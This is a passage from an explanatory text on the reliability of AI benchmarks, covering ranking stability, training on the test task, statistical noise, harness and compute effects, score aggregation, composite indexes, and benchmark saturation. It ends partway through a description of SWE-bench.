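The rebuilt test set was still very similar to the old one. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have picked the same winners if they had spent the 2010s competing on very different pictures. They built a dataset on the same scale as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but changed almost everything else. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot has unrelated categories such as "cleats" and "batter" and shares none with ImageNet. People had checked ImageNet's labels, but a program chose ImageNot's images from the web by finding captions that resembled the dictionary definition of each category, so many of its labels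 are wrong.

Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine architectures from the ImageNet era, from AlexNet in 2012 to later designs such as vision transformers, and trained each from scratch on the new images. Earlier studies had mostly taken models already trained on ImageNet and tested them on new images. Retraining instead tests the design of the network, which researchers had used ImageNet to choose.

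Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine networks ranked in the same order. Their relative gains were also nearly the same. On both datasets the best network got about one and a half times as many images right as AlexNet, and across all nine networks the relative gains on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

The experimenters knew which ranking to expect, and they could have kept adjusting a network's settings until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they gave every architecture the same tuning budget, limited tuning to a few settings, and agreed to widen the search only if a network failed to train at all.

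Nine famous architectures are an easy test in one respect, because they span a decade and some differ greatly in accuracy, whereas closely matched models are harder to rank. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped or otherwise distorted the test images, the top two networks swapped places on both datasets. They also note that earlier work with smaller, older datasets had reproduced ImageNet's order less cleanly. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against corrected labels and found that old and corrected accuracy were strongly linked for the weaker half of its models but less so among the best. The ImageNet evidence therefore supports trusting large differences between models much more than small ones at the top.

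Within those limits, the result held under conditions that most people would have expected to spoil it. Hardt's group even concludes, in theoretical work summarised by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that when annotators are unreliable, collecting only one label per item is best for ranking models. Researchers often made use of this stability by searching for a good architecture on CIFAR-10, which took less compute, and then scaling up the winner to ImageNet, much as laboratories now do with small language models. This worked because architectures ranked in largely the same order on both benchmarks.

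### What changed with language models

Everyone who competed on ImageNet trained on the same images, but developers of language models choose their own training data, often keep it secret, and may include a lot of material that resembles the test. In terms of the formula above, a model's score now depends on its skill plus its preparation for that test. A model with a skill of 1.0 and a preparation bonus of 0.4 will beat one with a skill of 1.2 and no preparation, but may lose to it on a test that neither was prepared for.

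Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much it matters when models are trained on the test task. They define this as any use of knowledge about the test when training a model, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data. Unlike contamination, it doesn't expose the model to the test questions themselves. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

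They scored 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, since around that time developers began to report practices of this kind. Newer models also tend to be bigger, so the comparison had to allow for computing power. The researchers estimated each model's training compute C as six times its number of parameters times the number of word pieces it had read, and fitted the equation

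accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N.

r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the point at which models begin to do better than that, α is the rate at which they then improve, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the lead of the newer models at equal compute, and is the number of interest.

The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, training each a little further on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones only slightly, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

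Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. This lead also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, so the remedy can remove an advantage known to come from practice.

The second experiment changed the form of the questions. In MMLU, the model is shown four options and picks a letter. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, and on these the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had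 apparently become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

The ranking of competing model families also changed. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models, an older research family, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Once all the models had equal practice, the three families' scores rose with compute in very similar ways, and none was clearly ahead.

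Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, more than 2,000 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and eventually everyone did it. Likewise, nobody can reliably check what a model was trained on, so it is more practical to give every model the same preparation before comparing them.

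Equal preparation can also remove a difference that matters. Someone who wants help with school mathematics today is better off with the model that scores 19 points higher, whatever the reason for its lead. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who plans to train the model further, because that training would probably shrink the lead.

### Later tests of the remedy

If differences in preparation disturb rankings, equal preparation should make different benchmarks agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by fine-tuning each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed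 on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Before fine-tuning, even tests of similar skills ranked the models differently. The average τ between the two mathematics benchmarks was only 0.55, compared with 0.84 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the adjusted scores, so one number roughly describes a model's skill once preparation is equal. For base models, perplexity, a measure related to pretraining loss, predicted the order after fine-tuning. This is useful because a laboratory can measure perplexity without a question-and-answer test.

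These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters and mostly from multiple-choice tests with at least 1,000 training examples. Nobody has shown that they hold for today's largest models or for agents that work on long projects. The method also requires the right to train the model, which outsiders often don't have for the best commercial models.

Fine-tuning models on the same material before comparing them may favour whichever model the material happens to suit. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

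Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one solved example, which teaches the model the form of the task. The model then answers each test question repeatedly, and training rewards answers that match its own majority answer, without using the answer key. The choice of example changed accuracy by less than one point. To check whether training on the test questions inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half the questions and scored them on the other half. The results were almost the same.

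*Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models developers who can each put resources into raising their model's score on one benchmark. Under ordinary scoring there is no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing the amount it puts in. If the organiser tunes every model before testing it, then under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof assumes that the organiser can give every model a suitable opportunity to adapt. Wang and Heckel's experiment suggests that this is difficult in practice.

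### Comparing a laboratory's own checkpoints

A laboratory can probably trust comparisons between its own checkpoints more than comparisons with a rival's models. It knows what data its own models were trained on, and it can train two versions that differ in a single respect and score them under identical conditions. It may know only the published score of a rival's model, and that score may be the best of many attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested several variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models, and published only the top one. In its simulation, a company that did this could overtake a company that submitted just one model, even if its own models were weaker on average.

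How much safer the internal comparison is depends on what the laboratory has changed. ImageNot tested the case where a new architecture is trained on the same data. Both versions have then had the same preparation, so if one wins clearly, the laboratory has good reason to trust the result.

Rankings are harder to trust when they compare models trained on different data, because the data itself may prepare a model for the test. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) makes a careful comparison. It trains models for Arabic, Hindi and Turkish on competing collections of text, tracks each over 30 billion tokens of training, and scores them on tasks chosen for low noise and a consistent order of models. These steps address chance and differences in set-up, but they can't show whether the winning text made the model better at Arabic or only better at the kind of question in the test.

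The risk is greatest when the laboratory uses the benchmark to help pick its data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this openly, by selecting web documents that resemble benchmark examples. A laboratory can get a similar effect unintentionally, because a team that tries fifty data mixes and keeps the highest-scoring one may well have kept the one most like the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive experiments scored on benchmarks.

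Wang and Heckel's main result shows how large the error can be when comparing closely related models. They compared a base model for mathematics with versions that other researchers had trained further. The published scores of these versions were 27 points higher on average. After Wang and Heckel familiarised all the models with the task, including the base model, the gap almost vanished, though one version that had learned from the answers of a much stronger model kept its lead. The ordinary scores greatly exaggerated most of the improvements even though all the models had the same origin, as a laboratory's checkpoints do.

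So the inference holds for changes that leave the data alone, but changes to data or post-training need a further check. The laboratory can train the old and new checkpoints briefly on the same practice exercises, then score them again. In the invented laboratory described earlier, Team A's programming data raised the coding score by four points. If the lead falls to half a point after this practice, the new data mostly made the model familiar with the test. If three points remain, the model has probably learned something more general. The choice of exercises can matter a lot, so the laboratory should repeat the check with a second set.

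A lead that disappears can still be useful. If the model is the final version and customers will ask for the same kind of code, they will benefit from its familiarity with that code. But if the checkpoint still has to go through post-training with plenty of coding exercises, the older data would probably have led to nearly the same model.

The extra practice also helps laboratories that test ideas on small models. Small models often do no better than guessing on a hard benchmark, so a laboratory can't tell from their scores whether a change helped. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models began to beat chance on MMLU at about the training compute of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at about the training compute of a model with 410 million. With this practice, a laboratory can use small models to compare changes that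 it would otherwise have to test in a much larger training run.

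## Noise, test conditions and the combining of many scores into one

Two models with equal preparation can still get different scores by luck. Suppose a model would solve 80% of an endless supply of tasks of some kind, and a laboratory tests it on n of them. The score will depend partly on which tasks happen to be in the test and on the model's luck with each. The usual size of this variation is the standard error,

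√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true success rate. With 500 tasks this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. With 30 tasks it is about 7.3. Scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the larger test could easily give anything from 76% to 84%, and the smaller one anything from 65% to 95%. To halve the error, the laboratory needs four times as many tasks.

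### Comparing two models

If a laboratory tests two such models on separate sets of 500 tasks, the errors combine, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. It is better to give both models the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Then only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the difference. If, of n shared tasks, the new model alone solves b and the old model alone solves c, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n.

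Suppose the old model solves 400 of 500 tasks and the new one solves 410, a gain of two percentage points. If the new model solved 30 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 20 that the old one solved, the standard error of the gain is 1.4 points. A fair coin tossed 50 times would split at least that unevenly about one time in five, so the gain may well be luck. If those counts were 12 and two, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and a coin tossed 14 times would split at least that unevenly only about one time in 80. Both cases produce the same two scores, so a laboratory can tell the cases apart only if it keeps the results for each task.

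Models usually generate text partly at random, so rerunning the same model gives a different score. In the 2026 lecture on evaluation, Lambert lists the typical variation between runs that Ai2 measured on 14 models while developing Olmo 3. It was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 0.88 on a test of following instructions, and 0.22 on MMLU. Averaging k runs divides this noise by √k but takes k times as much compute.

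More runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Ai2 averaged 32 runs on AIME 24, which has 30 mathematics problems, and the average varied by only 0.54 points. A different set of 30 problems might still have changed the average by several points. As a rule, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise.

### Merging gains that don't exist

Suppose the invented laboratory described earlier tests twenty changes on a 500-task eval, none has any real effect, and each measured difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. About seven changes will still show a gain of half a point or more. Those gains will average about 1.5 points, so together the seven changes will appear to add about ten points to the score.

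The effect of noise can be worse if all the teams compare their changes with a single run of the current model. If that run happened to score low, most of the twenty changes will look like improvements.

The laboratory can protect itself by scoring the merged model against the current one in fresh runs, preferably on tasks that were not used to choose the changes. It can also set a higher bar for each change, much as the Ladder does, but then it will reject many real improvements of half a point. To detect those reliably, it would need a much bigger test. If the two models disagree on 10% of tasks, the test needs about 16,000 tasks to bring the standard error of the difference between their scores down to a quarter of a point.

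### Which evals predict the large model

A laboratory that tests its ideas on small models also needs to know which evals will rank those ideas in the same order at full size. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ai2, compared 30 benchmarks on this, using models that earlier researchers had trained on 25 different collections of text, in sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters. Its measure, decision accuracy, is the share of all pairs of collections that the small models rank in the same order as the billion-parameter models, so guessing gives 50%.

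They then looked for something cheap to measure that would predict decision accuracy:

- Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models of similar training compute, divided by their average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the average.

Suppose models score from 40 to 50 on a benchmark, with an average of 45, and one model's score varies by 0.5 across its last checkpoints. The signal is then 10/45, or 22%, the noise is 0.5/45, or 1.1%, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

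The last checkpoints of a run are almost the same model, so most of the variation in their scores is accidental. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of a billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. To check that variation between checkpoints was a fair measure of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models that differed only in their random starting values or the order of their data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs.

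Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. Here are some of the results. The ratios come from billion-parameter models with the usual scores, and decision accuracy shows how well 150-million-parameter models predicted the order of the billion-parameter ones:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, probability score |
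|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 11.8 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.8 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

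Small models solve hardly any of the problems in either mathematics benchmark, so a laboratory that used their usual scores to choose its data would do about as well by choosing at random. The last column uses a different score, bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This score can differ between models even when they solve none of the problems, and it predicts the order of the larger models well. Using it improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks.

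Heineman and colleagues also got better decisions by removing tasks. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and the 16 with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. Some of the weaker subjects probably had faulty questions, since ten of the 20 with the lowest ratios were also among 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their items. But dropping the other 41 subjects narrows the range of knowledge tested.

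A high ratio doesn't show that a benchmark measures the right thing. Decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same benchmark, so training text that resembles the test can raise both models' scores and make the benchmark look reliable. The laboratory would still need the equal-practice check from the previous section. The largest models in the ranking experiment had a billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models.

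### The set-up around the model

A score also depends on how the tester runs the model. For agents, this includes the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and decides what it sees at each step. Lambert collects examples of how much such details matter:

- A mismatch in answer format can take a model from 60% to almost zero.
- Bugs in vLLM, a program for running models, kept one model's success rate at calling tools below 20%. After repairs it was 99.9%.
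- On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points.

The harness can have an even bigger effect. On one part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, a harness raised a model's score from 0% to 97.1%.

Keeping test conditions the same inside one laboratory is mostly a matter of discipline. If every team uses the same harness, prompts and time limits, a difference in score should come from the model. When models from different companies are compared, no choice of harness is neutral. Developers train their models in their own harnesses, so a common harness may put some models at a disadvantage, but letting each company use its own means the test compares harnesses as well as models. Customers may still prefer that test if they will buy the model and harness together. A laboratory that wants to know whether its rival has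 a better model needs a common harness, though the comparison will probably be somewhat unfair.

### A score needs a budget

Reasoning models can work on a problem for minutes or days, and they often do better with more time. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks therefore hide how capable models are and how dangerous they might be. He wants evaluators to plot performance against the amount of computation used.

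Brown gave an example in *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), an interview on the No Priors podcast. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its published scores on some benchmarks were only a few points above those of GPT-5.4, and people doubted that it was much better. Brown says that the older model thought for much longer at maximum settings, and that the newer one was far ahead when both had the same thinking time. He considers it impractical to let each model run until its score stops rising, as people often suggest, because current models with suitable software around them can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks. An evaluator therefore has to set a budget in money, time or tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), or else show the whole curve of score against budget.

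Brown has an interest in this argument, since it makes OpenAI's model look better, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found much the same. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. AISI also estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours.

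A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that when a task would take a skilled person ten times as long, an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older models did, so a low limit can make progress look slower than it is.

More computation doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation is most useful where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) considers a score at one fixed budget enough for most purposes if performance reliably levels off with little computation. Brown's argument is strongest for long agent tasks, where performance often doesn't level off that early.

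Which of two models scores higher can depend on the budget per task. If one model solves 60% of tasks at $1 each and 65% at $10, while another solves 55% and 75%, the first is better at the lower budget and the second at the higher one. A team inside a laboratory can also raise its score by making the model think for longer. Unless the laboratory records the tokens used, it may mistake the higher score for an improvement in ability, merge the change, and then find that the model costs twice as much to run.

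### Turning many scores into one

A laboratory with fifty reliable evals still has to decide which model is best overall. Wei thought a good eval needed a single number, and most benchmarks with several tasks get one by averaging the task scores. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, describe averaging as an unspoken principle and propose voting rules instead, but both approaches have drawbacks.

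Tasks with a wide spread of scores have more influence on an average. Suppose model A scores 80 on a yes-or-no coding test and 70 on a writing test, while B scores 60 and 78. A leads on average by 75 to 69. If the answer key for 70% of the coding questions is replaced with random answers, every model will get about half of those questions right, so A's coding score will fall to 59 and B's to 53. A is still the better coder, but B now leads on average by 65.5 to 64.5 because the coding scores are closer together.

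A laboratory can avoid this by ignoring the size of the differences and counting wins. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three, and so leads by two wins to one. The laboratory then adds two weak models, C and D. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks but fall between them on the third:

| Task | Order, best first | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 |
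| 3 | B, C, D, A | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 |

B now leads A by 7 to 6, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on two of the three tasks. Anyone who can add models to the list can therefore change the winner.

Adding a model can also reverse the order of two others in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on a history test by accuracy, speed and length of answer, then averaged the three ranks. Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They could produce such a reversal in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

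If we compare models two at a time and pick the one that wins on more measures, the results can be circular. On a logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen 1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen 1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. No ranking of the three models fits all of these results.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only the order of models on each task can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

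- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- No single task decides every comparison.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on which other models are present.

Counting wins violates the last condition. Plain averages use the actual scores, so the theorem does not apply to them, but this also exposes them to the problem in the coding example.

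Zhang and Hardt also measured how serious this is for 18 existing benchmarks. They defined diversity as how much a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of models, and sensitivity as the largest change in the overall ranking that irrelevant changes could cause. They tested benchmarks that average scores by adding random labels, as in the coding example, and benchmarks that count wins by adding weaker models. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 among those that average scores and 0.61 among those that count wins.

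SuperGLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst change could move a model by a third of the list. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change could move a model by 86% of the list. Zhang and Hardt found these worst cases by searching for the most damaging changes, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard should do much less harm.

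Arrow's theorem also requires the rule to work for every conceivable set of results, but real tasks often rank models similarly. Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases where the models can be placed along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. When this is possible, comparing pairs of models by majority gives a consistent order. It was possible in all subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried. Combining several coding tests is therefore less of a problem than combining coding, safety and speed.

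A laboratory that compares each change only with its current model has just two candidates at a time, but a circle can still form over several decisions. Suppose it accepts any change that improves two of three evals. The first change adds one point to each of two evals and takes five from the third. The next two changes follow the same pattern, each with the five-point loss on a different eval. The laboratory accepts all three, and the model ends up three points worse on every eval. The laboratory can prevent this by also comparing the model with a much older version.

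### Two indexes in current use

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average that the testing company publishes for most major models. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, from November 2026, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

| Category | Eval | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: simulated business projects | 91 | 15% |
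| | AutomationBench-AA: work across several office applications | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: command-line tasks | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific computing | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2: hard physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience: factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 3,000 | 15% |
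| | HLE-Diamond: hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing them with each other, so a model's rating could change whenever a new model arrives. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index.

Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same published conditions, so its index is a better basis for comparing AI companies than their own announcements. But several of its evals are small. If each eval is treated as a set of pass-or-fail tasks with a 50% success rate, the index has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Repeated runs and shared tasks make comparisons more precise, but a lead of one point is still weak evidence. In July 2026, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that three points separated the top three models on an earlier version of the index.

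Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 under version 4.0 in May, according to a copy of the table in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), and 56 under version 4.1 in July. The total can also hide large differences between categories. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. Raschka uses the index as a broad check on new models and warns that it can't show which design choice made one better.

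The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is better suited to comparisons over several years. It combines 41 benchmarks, and no model has to take them all. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. It assumes that a model of capability C gets an expected score of

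1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together.

For example, if an easy benchmark has D = 0 and a hard one has D = 3, both with α = 1, then a model that scores 88% on the easy one and another that scores 27% on the hard one both have a capability of about 2. The two models can be compared without taking the same test because other models have taken both benchmarks, which lets the method place the benchmarks on one scale. The published numbers use a different scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort a score of 150.

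Old benchmarks can therefore drop out as models master them, and new ones can replace them without interrupting the record. But this assumes that one number describes a model's ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, which doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty, and tries four kinds of ability instead. The fit also can't correct for differences in test conditions, and Epoch AI lists better like-for-like testing among the things it still needs.

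According to *Epoch AI*, an online entry on the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of the method with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The combined score can show whether the company's models are improving faster than before. It is less useful for deciding which change to merge, because a change that helps coding and harms writing may leave the score unchanged.

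A laboratory that did try to raise its score on an index would be choosing its research according to the index's weights. Under the Artificial Analysis weights, a team can raise the total by one point by gaining about 7 points on FrontierCode or 20 on GDP.pdf, so it would have good reason to neglect long documents. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." He grants that raising scores is expensive, but says that laboratories know much better how to do it than how to make meaningful benchmarks for the most capable models. Artificial Analysis changed which evals its index included five times between January and October 2026.

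## How ceilings, faulty tests and leaked answers end a benchmark's usefulness

Some of this turnover is unavoidable, because benchmarks become less useful over time. As models approach the top score, faulty tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures. Public tasks and their answers also end up in training data. SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark from August 2024 until early 2026, had all of these problems, and OpenAI's audit makes it an unusually well-documented case.

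### Measuring saturation

People usually judge by eye whether a benchmark is saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) devised a formula for measuring saturation and applied it to 60 text-only benchmarks, many of which developers regularly include in reports on their models. They call a benchmark saturated only if its best scores are both near the ceiling and too close to tell apart statistically. If the best scores are close together but still low, they call the benchmark stagnated. A new kind of model may then spread the scores out again.

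Their index works as follows:

1. Take the five best scores on the benchmark, from s₁ down to s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between s₁ and s₅. The formula is the usual one, except that it uses √n in place of the number of test items n: SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n).
3. Divide the gap by this error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
4. Compute the index, exp(−R²). It is 1 when the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

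On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored from 98.2% to 99.2%. Dividing that 1-point spread by the standard error of 3.4 points gives an R of about 0.3 and a saturation index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult academic questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points, and the index is 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues treat an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

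That count depends heavily on the second step. Using √n treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it makes the scores look much noisier than they are. With the ordinary standard error, the gap on MATH-500 would be 1.4 times the error, and the index would drop from 0.92 to 0.14. When they tried the ordinary error on all 60 benchmarks, the order from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. We can therefore trust the study more on which benchmarks are most saturated than on how many are saturated.

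The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to keep answers from leaking, has an index of 0.99, although the best models score only about 79% on it. It may be stagnated by the study's definition, so the 29 probably include some benchmarks that still have room for higher scores.

### Which benchmarks last longer

The researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to see which were associated with saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the properties together. Part of the advantage of large tests comes from how the index is calculated, because more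 items mean a smaller standard error.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Experts can write harder questions, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may still explain part of the difference. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Frequently cited benchmarks were also no more saturated than less cited ones, once the analysis allowed for age.

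The study found that hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, and takes this as evidence that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it. But just four of its 60 benchmarks were private, so it could have detected only a very large effect. The conclusion is still reasonable, because although secrecy can stop a model from memorising the answers, a model that gets better at mathematics will also do better on a secret mathematics test.

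For the same reason, Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as bad in itself. If a test is sound and covers an ability well, top scores mean that models have mastered that ability. A laboratory can then keep the test to check that later changes haven't weakened it.

### How quickly scores now rise

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared at the end of 2023 and stayed useful for about two years. Some later, much harder tests have lasted less time. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its collection of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

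ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments, much like video games, whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used the standard harness, which lets it keep notes as it goes.

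But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the same model, gives a score of 99.9% and calls the benchmark saturated. The harness probably explains most of the gap. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness in November and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). So a laboratory could still use the standard harness to compare its models after the adapted one had stopped being useful.

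### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts from an "issue", a user's report of a fault or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before anyone fixed the problem, and has to change the code to resolve it.

A computer then runs two sets of tests on the result. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model isn't shown any tests, and it gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

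The programmers who made the original fix wrote most of the tests. They were checking their own solution and had no reason to make sure that a different one would also pass. Some issues were too vague to show what the tests would require, and some tests failed for reasons unrelated to the solution, such as the computer's Python version.

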